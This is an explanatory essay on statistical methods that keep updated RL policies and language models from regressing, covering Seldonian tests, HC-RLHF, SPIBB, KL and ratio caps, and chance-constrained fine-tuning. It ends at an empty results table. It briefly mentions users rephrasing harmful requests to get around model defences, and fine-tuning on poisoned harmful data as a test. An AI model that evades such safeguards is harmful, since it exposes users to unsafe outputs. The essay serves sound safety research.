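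The marketing data also show how far a lower bound can fall below an estimate. In one test with 100,000 trajectories, Thomas compared a new advertising policy with an old one that had a click rate of 0.432%. The new policy's estimated click rate was 0.484%, with a 95% lower bound of 0.447%. Using the bound removed about 70% of the estimated gain, but the new policy still passed because the bound was above the old rate. The new policy's true click rate was 0.496%.

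Thomas and colleagues observed error rates far below the permitted 5%, with no bad releases on the gridworld or the marketing problem and a rate below 0.6% on mountain car. The marketing result comes from only ten runs, too few to confirm a 5% limit. A low rate is also easy to achieve when most candidates are good, because a test can only make this kind of error on a bad one. The initial policies could be improved a lot, so the experiments were not a demanding test of the limit.

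*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) reports a harder trial, also using mountain car. Jiang and Li scored each candidate policy by its estimated value minus C standard errors, and released the highest-scoring one if its score beat the incumbent. With C = 0, this is the expected-improvement rule. When the candidates were mostly good, C = 0 gave the best results. When Jiang and Li instead trained candidates to perform as badly as possible, the procedure became less safe as C got smaller. Caution therefore helped only when bad candidates were common, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that strict thresholds suit a developer whose proposals mostly fail.

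### Repeated updates and the erratum

For a system that keeps learning, Thomas and colleagues propose Daedalus, which runs the best policy approved so far, collects new trajectories, and then searches for another candidate and tests it. Each round has an error level of δ. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, which would have meant that the risk stopped growing after the second round.

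The published formula for the risk of at least one regression over k rounds was wrong. Dohyun P. Kim found the mistake, and Thomas corrected the bound to kδ in the 2017 erratum, where δ is the risk allowed in each round. For ten rounds at 5%, the corrected bound is 50%, while the published formula would have given 10%. At twenty rounds the corrected bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. The true risk may be lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is 40% for ten rounds, but the rounds share training data and Thomas leaves open whether this tighter bound holds. The correction doesn't affect the guarantee for any single round.

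The experiments also used a variant, Daedalus2, which keeps old test data and reuses them in later rounds. This makes later tests more powerful, but it no longer strictly separates choosing a policy from testing it, because the result of one test influences which policy collects the next data. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small, and the low error rates are consistent with that. However, the guarantee for Daedalus2 with the concentration bound strictly holds only until the first change of policy.

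### Seldonian algorithms

The same procedure can limit harms other than a lower score. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

P(g(model returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses g, a measure of bad behaviour that is positive when the model is unacceptable. The user can choose several such measures, each with its own error level, and the algorithm tries to maximise its objective within these limits. An algorithm is called quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a convenient but not strictly true assumption, such as that an average is normally distributed.

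A more common approach is to subtract a penalty for bad behaviour from the objective. The 2019 paper compares the two approaches in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin to inject before a meal. The measure g was the increase in low blood sugar relative to the initial policy, so this was a regression test in the sense of the second rule. A standard algorithm picked the policy with the best estimated score, which included a heavy penalty for low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, it often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of simulated data.

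The blood sugar experiment is the clearest experimental support for testing. The standard algorithm's objective penalized low blood sugar, but its noisy estimates led it to choose updates that made low blood sugar more common. However, the algorithm used raw importance-sampling estimates without adjustment, and using a posterior mean would probably have avoided some of the bad choices. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against applying the expected-improvement rule to raw estimates than against the rule itself.

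*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares high-probability bounds with conformal guarantees and concludes that neither kind is always better, though high-probability bounds are more conservative.

### HC-RLHF: a safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian framework to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harmfulness but doesn't specify how likely the trained model is to meet that limit.

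Both methods measure helpfulness and harmfulness separately, while ordinary RLHF mixes them together. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for which is more helpful and once for which is more harmful. The first set of labels trains a reward model r(x, y), and the second trains a cost model C(x, y), which gives more harmful responses higher values. HC-RLHF then has two steps.

In the first, training maximises the reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

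average cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The threshold τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept, and K(δ) is a safety margin that grows as δ or the amount of data shrinks. During training, the program raises the weight on cost when the model's average cost plus this margin exceeds τ, and lowers it when the sum is below τ. With a batch of 128 responses, 4,000 test prompts and δ = 10%, Chittepu and colleagues' formula gives K ≈ 0.5, so training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold.

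In the second step, the trained model answers the 4,000 held-out prompts, the cost model scores the responses, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is at or below τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model. The bound is only about 0.02 standard deviations above the measured average, so a model that satisfied the training constraint should pass easily unless it had overfitted badly.

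Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with HC-RLHF and, separately, with Safe RLHF. According to the cost model, HC-RLHF led to fewer harmful responses on all three. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF response higher 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

| | LLaMA3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe share of HC-RLHF responses with the higher reward | 99% | 98% | 99% |
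| Safe share of HC-RLHF responses with the lower reward | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Helpfulness: HC-RLHF wins / losses | 55 / 30 | 57 / 29 | similar trend, no figures |
| Harmlessness: HC-RLHF wins / losses | 46 / 29 | 49 / 33 | similar trend, no figures |

The gain in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the gain in harmlessness is less clear. Two equally harmless models would show a gap at least as large as LLaMA's about 6% of the time by chance, and one at least as large as Qwen2.5's about 10% of the time. Still, the extra caution in training did not make the models less helpful, which is a good sign.

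To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 10%. No run returned an unsafe model, which puts a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below δ. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment shows that the training step works, not that the test can catch a bad model. In another experiment, on LLaMA3.2-3B, they ran one trial at each of five thresholds, lowering τ from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12.

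The guarantee also assumes that deployed models receive the same mix of prompts that was used in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to get around a model's defences, and that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common.

### From a fixed threshold to a regression test

HC-RLHF limits a model's average cost to a fixed threshold, τ, without comparing it with that of the model already in service (the incumbent). If τ is 0 and the incumbent's average cost is −10, a candidate with an average cost of −2 would pass, although it is much more harmful than the incumbent. Conversely, if the incumbent's average cost is 1 and the candidate's is 0.5, the candidate fails and the more harmful model stays in use. Chittepu and colleagues treat "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, but for a deployed system that is true only if the incumbent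 meets the threshold.

It is also unclear what the fixed threshold, an average cost of 0, means in terms of actual harm. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful. Adding 5 to the cost of every response to a prompt would leave all these comparisons unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine where zero lies. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF omits those terms.

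Comparing the candidate with the incumbent solves both problems. The diabetes experiment already used a measure of this form. For each held-out prompt xᵢ, the developer samples one response from each model and computes

dᵢ = C(xᵢ, candidate's response) − C(xᵢ, incumbent's response).

Any constant that the cost model adds to all responses to a prompt cancels out. The developer then releases the candidate only if

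average of d + t · s / √n ≤ ε,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, t is the cut-off from the t-distribution and ε is the tolerance, now in units of cost. If 4,000 differences average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 5, the upper bound at δ = 5% is 0.10 + 1.645 × 5/√4,000 = 0.23. The candidate passes if the developer tolerates an increase of 0.25, and fails at 0.20. Training needs the matching change, with the incumbent's average cost plus ε in place of τ in the pessimistic constraint.

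The developer can add a second test of the same form for helpfulness and require the candidate to pass both. With a single candidate, each test can use the full error level δ, because a candidate that breaks either limit has at most a δ chance of passing the test for that limit.

### Why long responses defeat importance weights

HC-RLHF uses no importance weights, although it is derived directly from a method based on them. A response's importance weight is the product of one factor for each token. Jiang and Li note that the variance of estimates that use such weights easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

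Suppose that at every token the incumbent chooses between two options with equal probability, and the candidate slightly prefers one of them, 57% to 43%. Each token then multiplies the response's weight by either 1.14 or 0.86, and the average square of this factor is 1.0196. For a response of 50 tokens, the average squared weight is 1.0196⁵⁰ = 2.6, so each recorded response carries about 40% as much information as a fresh one. For 500 tokens, the average squared weight is about 16,400, so 100,000 recorded responses carry about as much information as six fresh ones. A typical response of that length gets a weight of 0.007. The average weight is still 1, but only because a few extremely rare responses have enormous weights, and the records will probably contain none of the most important ones.

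An importance-weighted estimate usually comes out too low because the records lack the rare heavy weights. When the score measures quality, this mostly wastes effort, since the candidate fails the test and the developer keeps the incumbent. When the score measures harm, a low estimate is dangerous because it makes the candidate look less harmful than it is. A developer who has to use importance weights should therefore put a lower bound on harmlessness, scored so that it is never negative, instead of an upper bound on harm.

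Better estimators help up to a point. A common fix, weighted importance sampling, divides by the average weight, which introduces some bias but reduces the variance. The doubly robust estimator that Jiang and Li propose starts from a prediction of the score and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction's errors. For a single step it is

predicted score of the candidate + w × (observed reward − predicted reward).

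If the predictions are good, the weighted term is small. Thomas and Brunskill extend this idea in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and report errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) gives up strict guarantees and uses a learned model of the environment to get approximate bounds from less data.

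Jiang and Li also prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when nothing is known about the environment's structure. For a single response, this limit is less discouraging than the exponential growth suggests. Adding a token to a text has a predictable result, so the only unavoidable randomness comes from the choice of prompt and from noise in the final score. But if the score comes from human raters who disagree, the variance of that noise is multiplied by the square of the full weight. To get near the limit, a developer would also need to predict the candidate's eventual score accurately from every partial response, which is hard without running the candidate.

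Running the candidate on stored prompts is usually simpler. The responses come from the policy under test, so every importance weight is 1, and a 5,000-token response is no harder to handle statistically than a five-token one. A doctor can't test a new insulin policy this way, because the outcome depends on a real patient's body.

Some outcomes of a language model also depend on how real people respond. A developer can't learn from stored prompts whether a user will come back next week, or how a long conversation would have gone if the third answer had been different. To estimate these outcomes, the developer has to simulate users, use old records and deal with the difficulties of importance weights, or expose some real users to the candidate.

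## The case for limiting change where evidence is thin

A test judges a finished candidate, so one bad change can lead the developer to reject all the good changes that came with it. The developer can also limit regressions during the update itself, so that the new model departs from the incumbent only as far as the evidence allows. The incumbent then serves as a fallback for individual decisions as well as for the whole model.

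### Small steps and trust regions

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed why large updates are risky when a task takes many steps. The usual way to improve a policy is to estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward that should follow it, and then always pick the action that seems to lead to the most reward. If values lie between 0 and 1 and no estimate is off by more than e, the new policy can still score up to 2γe/(1 − γ) lower than the old one, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.9, an error of one point (0.01) allows a fall of 18 points.

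Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, mixes the two policies:

new policy = (1 − μ) · π0 + μ · π1.

Let A be the average amount by which the candidate's choices beat the incumbent's, in the situations the incumbent visits, if the incumbent takes over again afterwards. Let D be the largest such difference, in either direction, in any situation. Kakade and Langford prove that

J(new policy) − J(π0) ≥ μ/(1 − γ) · [A − 2μγD / (1 − γ(1 − μ))].

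When μ is small, the gain grows in proportion to μ and the penalty in proportion to μ², so a small enough step is certain to improve the policy if A is positive. With rewards between 0 and 1, setting μ = (1 − γ)A/4 guarantees a gain of at least A²/8. For γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, the new policy follows the candidate in only 0.25% of decisions, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The penalty disappears when a language model answers each prompt once and the whole response counts as one action, because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. If the developer sends 10% of prompts to the candidate, the average score changes by exactly a tenth of Δ, whether Δ is a gain or a loss. The penalty returns in a conversation, because a poor early answer changes what the user asks next.

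Trust-region methods directly limit the distance between the new policy and the old one, often measured as a KL divergence. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that similar policies lead to similar situations, so values estimated under the old policy are a good guide to the new one. The guarantee has the same general form as before, with the new score at least the incumbent's score minus a penalty that grows with the distance moved. It is harder to keep in practice, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that no version of conservative policy iteration retains its step-by-step guarantee when the values come from an approximation, such as a neural network.

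### Copying the incumbent where records are scarce

A trust region restricts all changes, whether well or poorly supported, while Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, restrict only the poorly supported ones. They were thinking of systems that run on many devices and can't be patched quickly, so a bad update could stay in use for a long time.

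The SPIBB method starts from records of the incumbent's behaviour and counts how often each state-action pair (an action taken in a particular situation) occurs. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the incumbent's probability for that action. Among the actions with counts of at least N, SPIBB gives all the remaining probability in that situation to the one with the highest estimated value. In a task with many steps, it then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats the process until nothing changes.

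Suppose a model can respond to a type of request with a short answer, a detailed answer or a clarifying question. The developer has 100 records from the incumbent and sets N = 20.

| | Short answer | Detailed answer | Clarifying question | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 50 | 40 | 10 | |
| Good responses among them | 25 | 28 | 9 | |
| Incumbent | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.62 |
| Greedy update | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
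| SPIBB update | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.72 |

The greedy update always asks a clarifying question because doing so succeeded in nine of ten records. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 56%, which would make the greedy policy worse than the incumbent. SPIBB keeps the probability of a clarifying question at 10% and moves the 50% for short answers to detailed ones, since both of those estimates rest on at least 40 records.

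A relaxed version of SPIBB may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raises it. If only two of the ten clarifying questions had gone well, the relaxed version would stop asking clarifying questions, while the strict version would still ask them 10% of the time. Only the strict version has a proof of safety.

The safety theorem concerns tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the records, the new policy's score is at least J(π0) − ζ, where

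ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √[(2/N) · ln(2 · S · K · 2^S / δ)] − [Ĵ(π1) − Ĵ(π0)].

In this formula, V is the largest possible absolute value of the total discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, N is the count threshold, S is the number of situations, K is the number of actions and δ is the error level. Ĵ(π1) and Ĵ(π0) are the scores of the new policy and the incumbent in a model of the task that the program estimated from the records. J is the true score from a fixed starting situation, and ζ serves as the tolerance. A higher threshold shrinks the first term but leaves fewer actions that the program may change.

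The guarantee is very weak at any threshold that people use. In the gridworld that Laroche and colleagues tested, S = 25, K = 4, γ = 0.95 and V = 1. With N = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term of ζ is about 128, although the score can only lie between 0 and 1. Bringing that term down to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action the program would change. The theorem therefore explains why copying the incumbent is sensible, but evidence that it is safe at realistic sample sizes has to come from experiments.

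### Average results and worst results

Laroche and colleagues repeated their gridworld experiment 100,000 times with fresh records. An agent had to cross a five-by-five board on which a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The researchers measured the average score and the average over the worst 1% of runs, called the 1% CVaR (conditional value at risk). The incumbent scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6.

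Ordinary reinforcement learning without a safeguard beat the incumbent on average but did much worse in its worst runs, sometimes even with very large data sets. The incumbent took some actions so rarely that a large data set might contain only one or two examples, and a lucky example could lead the program to build a whole policy around that action. The relaxed version of SPIBB outperformed the incumbent even in the worst 1% of runs. The strict version did slightly less well, and it did worse than the incumbent when the threshold was low and there were only ten trajectories.

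A third method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, matched SPIBB on average but had some catastrophic runs on small data sets. It also worked only in a narrow range of penalty weights. It did well at 0.003, but at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect, and at 0.004 the agent was too cautious to approach the goal. Laroche and colleagues also ran the test-based method of Thomas and colleagues, which was nearly safe but improved less. They set its error level to 90% because that gave the best compromise in their search, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a test at 5% would perform.

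The quality of the incumbent made a large difference. On randomly generated tasks with a poor incumbent, ordinary reinforcement learning did better on average than SPIBB on small data sets and was also safe, since almost any change was an improvement. With an incumbent close to the best possible policy, SPIBB was the only method that Laroche and colleagues judged safe in the worst 1% of runs. Under their approximate standard, a loss half as large as the remaining room for improvement still counted as good performance.

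In another experiment, a neural network learned to steer a simulated helicopter. Position and speed vary continuously, so the exact same situation never occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues therefore replaced counts with pseudo-counts, in which each record of the same action adds at most 1, depending on how close its situation was. Across 300 training runs at each setting, the unprotected network was worse than the incumbent on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the average at thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

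### A softer limit and a faulty proof

A fixed threshold treats 19 records as worthless and 20 as sufficient. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget for each situation:

the sum over actions of e(action) · |new probability − incumbent's probability| ≤ budget.

The weight e(action) is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records of that action. In the example above, with e = 1/√n, the SPIBB update uses a budget of 0.15. With the same budget, the soft version would move 33 percentage points from short answers to clarifying questions, giving an estimated score of 0.75. The soft version allows a limited but risky shift toward an action with ten records when the estimated benefit is large enough.

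In experiments on random tasks with a strong incumbent, the soft version beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the helicopter task, with 10,000 recorded steps and the best budget setting, its worst 10% of runs averaged higher than the incumbent's overall average.

However, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the main proof of safety was wrong. It assumed that the program's uncertainty about the next step is at most a fixed multiple of its uncertainty about the current one. But if a situation leads to n others with equal probability, each of them gets only about 1/n of the records, so the uncertainty is at least √n times as large. For any discount factor above about 0.71, two branches are enough to break the assumption. In random tasks with discount factors above 0.6, they found no case in which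 the assumption held everywhere.

They repaired the proof by adding a requirement that the new policy must also look at least as good as the incumbent in every situation, judged by the rewards that followed each action. But in their performance experiments they ran this provably safe version with δ = 1. The theorem holds with probability 1 − δ, so at that setting it guarantees nothing. They say they chose settings for performance alone, and they conclude from separate tests that the guarantees become useful only with huge amounts of data. The best-performing variant in the family had no proof.

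### What a KL penalty guarantees

Most developers who use reinforcement learning already keep the candidate near the incumbent with a KL penalty. Whether this limits harm depends on how much the score changes for a given KL divergence.

For a single prompt, the total variation distance between two models is half the sum, over all responses, of |π1(y | x) − π0(y | x)|. It measures how much probability training has moved from some responses to others. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the worst case is that every response that lost probability scored 1 and every response that gained it scored 0. The score then falls by exactly the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that this distance is at most √(KL/2), so

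J(π0) − J(π1) ≤ √(KL/2).

The same bound holds for the average over prompts, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

| KL divergence | Largest possible fall in a score between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 or more | 1 (no limit) |

The bound is fairly tight. In the earlier example, where refusals drop from 90% to 50%, the bound is 0.50 and the actual change is 0.40. At a divergence of 2, a candidate that refuses no harmful requests could replace an incumbent that refuses 86% of them.

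This protection has an advantage over testing because it covers every score at once, including scores that nobody has thought to measure. A developer who has verified a divergence of 0.02 knows that no behaviour's frequency has changed by more than ten percentage points on the prompts in question.

A divergence that small is hard to achieve in long responses, because divergence adds up across tokens. In the earlier example of importance weights, where the candidate prefers one of two options by 57% to 43%, each token adds about 0.01. A two-token answer reaches a limit of 0.02, and after about 200 tokens the bound no longer rules anything out.

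A penalty also differs from a limit, because training can move any distance from the incumbent if the reward gained outweighs the penalty. The penalty weight β does imply a limit if the training reward lies between 0 and 1 and training finds the exact optimum. In that case the divergence is at most 1/(8β²), and any other score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1/(4β). With β = 2.5, the largest fall is 0.10, and a model that was right 70% of the time could improve to about 78%. With β = 1, it could improve to 86%, but another score could fall by up to 0.25. If β is 0.25 or less, there is no guarantee. Real reward models often give scores outside this range, and training does not reach the exact optimum, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to measure the divergence after training.

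The choice of reference policy also matters. Huang and colleagues recommended resetting the reference to the latest policy so that training doesn't stall. But small steps can add up to a change of any size, and Nadjahi and colleagues note that when the reference moves with every update on a fixed data set, training ends up at the same policy that unprotected training would have found.

Even a small average divergence can hide serious harm. If 1% of prompts have a divergence of 2 and the rest have none, the average is 0.02, although the model's behaviour on that 1% may have changed almost completely. Entesari and Fazlyab's chance-constrained training limits the share of such prompts directly. A small divergence also allows rare harms to become much more frequent. If the incumbent gives a dangerous response 0.1% of the time, a divergence of 0.02 allows the candidate to do so about 1.2% of the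 time, a twelvefold increase that is still well within the ten-point limit.

### Conformal policy control

A cap on the ratio between the two models' probabilities handles rare harms better. If no response is more than three times as likely under the new model as under the incumbent, a dangerous response that occurred 0.1% of the time can occur at most 0.3% of the time. *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses such a cap and sets it from data. The paper criticises KL weights and trust-region sizes because they don't correspond to any failure rate a user could state, so developers have to find a good value by trial and error.

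The user instead states a limit α on the expected loss, where the loss might be 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 otherwise. For a cap c, the method defines a new policy that is proportional to

min[π1(y | x), c · π0(y | x)].

Suppose the incumbent gives a short answer 50% of the time, a detailed answer 40% of the time and a clarifying question 10% of the time, while a candidate gives a short answer 10% of the time, a detailed answer 30% of the time and a clarifying question 60% of the time.

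| Cap c | Short answer | Detailed answer | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less (the incumbent) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 6 or more (the candidate) | 10% | 30% | 60% |

At c = 2, the cap cuts the clarifying question from 60% to 20%. Rescaling the three figures to total 100% then raises it to 33%, so the final ratio can exceed c, but it still has a known maximum.

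To choose c, the program starts with the smallest value and works upwards. At each value, it estimates the new policy's loss by reweighting records from the incumbent, and adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight to allow for the unknown next case. It stops as soon as the estimate exceeds α and uses the last value that passed. The cap prevents the very large importance weights that make long responses hard to evaluate from old records.

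A developer can use the result without retraining. The system draws a response from the candidate, accepts it with probability min[1, c · π0(y | x)/π1(y | x)], and draws again after a rejection. With c = 2 in the example, it accepts every short or detailed answer and a third of the clarifying questions, so it needs about 1.7 draws per response. For a 500-token response in the 57%-to-43% example, the same cap would require about six draws. The developer also has to keep the incumbent running to compute the ratio.

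The guarantee is that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. The incumbent must itself have an expected loss of at most α, and the mix of prompts must stay the same. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

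This limits the expected loss, averaged over the random choice of calibration data, but it doesn't directly limit the probability of a bad release. A procedure that produced a model with no failures half the time and a model with a 10% failure rate the other half would satisfy a limit of 5%. The limit on the average does imply a weak limit on the probability, because a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. To ensure that the failure rate exceeds 20% at most 5% of the time, a developer would therefore need to set α = 1%, ignoring the term with s.

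The paper reports three main experiments:

- The first used medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered. A filter removed doubtful claims, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, this share averaged no more than the target at every target level, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as rival methods did. The experiment tested the calibration step on a filter threshold and did not involve a ratio cap.
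- In the second, a program chose which examples to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, while avoiding examples that the researchers had marked as off limits. The method kept violations at the target of 20% while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.
- The third is the closest to fine-tuning a language model. A model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens in an artificial version of protein design, and the researchers retrained it over several rounds. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. With limits above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

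In another comparison, a standard optimiser that learns its constraints as it goes broke them more often than the 40% target at all three settings tested. The capped version stayed well below the target and found solutions that were about as good or better.

These results show that a cap can make an unacceptable candidate usable, where a pass-or-fail test could only reject it. However, the experiments were very different from deploying an assistant. A 60% limit on invalid sequences was reasonable in the third experiment because each one only wasted an attempt, but nobody would accept an assistant that gave harmful answers 60% of the time.

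### Counts do not carry over to text

SPIBB depends on seeing the same situation many times, which almost never happens in text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token openings. Nearly every long response in a developer's records occurs only once, so with any threshold above 1, SPIBB would copy the incumbent almost everywhere. The safety theorem doesn't help, because the 2^S inside its logarithm makes the required count grow in proportion to the number of situations. Text also branches at every token, and the proof for the soft version fails for that structure.

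Pseudo-counts would need a measure of similarity between texts. Nearby helicopter positions usually call for similar actions, but two prompts that differ by a single word, such as "not", can call for opposite answers. A developer could try measuring similarity by the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the prompts, but if a dangerous request has a representation close to that of a harmless one, the harmless records will make the dangerous case look well tested.

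A coarser version is more practical. The developer can count test results by slice, such as a language or topic, and keep sending prompts from slices with few results to the incumbent model. This preserves the main idea of SPIBB, but the developer has to run two models and classify prompts correctly.

### How closeness blocks improvement

The Pinsker bound applies to gains as well as losses. A developer who limits the divergence to 0.02 to rule out a ten-point fall has also ruled out any gain of more than ten points. Teaching a model a new skill requires making some responses common that the incumbent almost never gave, and a KL limit or a ratio cap prevents this. SPIBB has a similar drawback. In the example, it leaves the clarifying question at 10%, even though that may be the best response by a wide margin.

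More data can loosen the restriction. The strict version of SPIBB still asks clarifying questions 10% of the time, so another 100 responses would bring the count to about 20, and the program could then adopt the action if the results still looked good. The relaxed version can drop an action after a few bad results, so it might never collect the data that would show those results were bad luck. Laroche and colleagues therefore suggest that the strict version may be better for a system that keeps collecting data between updates. The incumbent's records can't show whether a change it never makes on its own would be an improvement, so the developer has to run the candidate to find out.

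## What counts as worse

After a developer runs both models on the same prompts, whether the candidate counts as worse depends on what the developer compares. Suppose each model answers 1,000 prompts, 900 in English and 100 in Welsh, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 100. The candidate scores 2 points higher than the incumbent on 880 of the English prompts, 20 points lower on the other 20, and 3 points lower on every Welsh prompt.

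| Unit of comparison | Result for the candidate |
|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | Gain of 1.06 points |
| Welsh prompts (a slice) | Loss of 3 points |
| Single prompts | 12% get worse |
| Worst 5% of changes | Average loss of 9.8 points |

If the developer tested many more prompts in the same proportions, it could be almost certain both that the average had risen and that the Welsh score had fallen. A rule that tests only the average would release this candidate nearly every time. The candidate's regression risk would be close to 0% if "worse" means a lower average, and close to 100% if it means a lower Welsh score. An error level of 5% therefore means little until the developer specifies which unit it applies to.

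### How an average hides large losses

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a cap on the average loss still allows large losses, using an example in which the loss takes only two values. The loss is the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a desired safe response. A loss of 2 means the response is about a seventh as likely as before.

Suppose a developer allows an average loss of 0.15 and considers any single loss above 1 unacceptable. An update causes a loss of 2 on 5% of prompts and no loss on the rest. Its average loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, which is within the limit, but one prompt in twenty has a loss twice the acceptable maximum. Testing the average loss wouldn't catch this, because the average is acceptable. With 1,000 test prompts, its 95% upper bound would be about 0.12, so the update would pass.

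The limit still gives some protection if no prompt improves. With an average loss of at most 0.15, at most 15% of prompts can lose more than 1, since a larger share would push the average over the limit. That protection disappears when gains can offset losses. If 40% of prompts lose 2 and the other 60% gain 1.4, the average improves slightly.

### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of such losses during training. Their safety set pairs each prompt xᵢ with a safe response yᵢ. The degradation on a pair is

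Dᵢ = ln π0(yᵢ | xᵢ) − ln π1(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where π0 is the reference model, from which fine-tuning starts, and π1 is the model in training. The constraint is

(share of pairs with Dᵢ > τ) ≤ α,

where τ is the largest acceptable degradation and α is the largest acceptable share of violations. Optimisers call this a chance constraint.

Training can't work with that share directly. It adjusts the model by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect a quantity, and a count usually doesn't change at all until some pair crosses the threshold. The method therefore replaces each pair's 0 or 1 with

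max[1 + b(Dᵢ − τ), 0],

where b is a positive slope. This value is never negative, and it is above 1 whenever Dᵢ exceeds τ, so its average is never below the true share of violations. If training keeps the average at or below α, the share is at or below α too. An exponential function would also work as an upper bound and would penalise large losses more heavily.

In the main experiments, τ = 0.1, b = 10 and α = 5%. At these settings the expression simplifies to 10Dᵢ when Dᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the constraint limits the average loss to 0.005. The method still controls an average, but improvements count as zero, so gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others. The limit is also much stricter than "5% of prompts" suggests. In a safety set of 5,000 pairs, 250 pairs could lose 0.1 each, but only 12 could lose 2 each. The two-valued update exceeds the limit by a factor of 20.

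The last part of the method corrects each training step. Let G be the average of the replacement values minus α, so that the constraint holds when G ≤ 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction v that reduces the task's training loss fastest. The method leaves v alone if

∇G · v ≤ −κG,

where ∇G is the gradient of G, the direction in which G rises fastest, and κ is a positive constant. Well inside the limit, this allows a step that raises G quickly. At the limit, it allows no increase. If v breaks the condition, the method uses

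v − λ∇G, with λ = (∇G · v + κG) / ‖∇G‖²,

which is the smallest correction that satisfies it. For a model with only two parameters, suppose v = (3, 4), ∇G = (0, 2) and G = 0. Then λ = 8/4 = 2, and the corrected step is (3, 0). It keeps the movement in the first parameter, which doesn't affect safety, and drops the movement in the second.

Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so that each small step would end inside the limit if the gradients were exact. But they estimate the gradients from ten safety pairs at a time, so training can overshoot the limit. The extra calculation roughly doubled the time per step.

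### What the constraint cost

Entesari and Fazlyab used three models (Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and three tasks: judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, and solving GSM8K's grade-school math problems. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses and used the result as the reference. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts with harmful responses, to imitate poisoned data. They used a classifier to judge each final model's responses to 700 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. The table gives the results for GSM8K.

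| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
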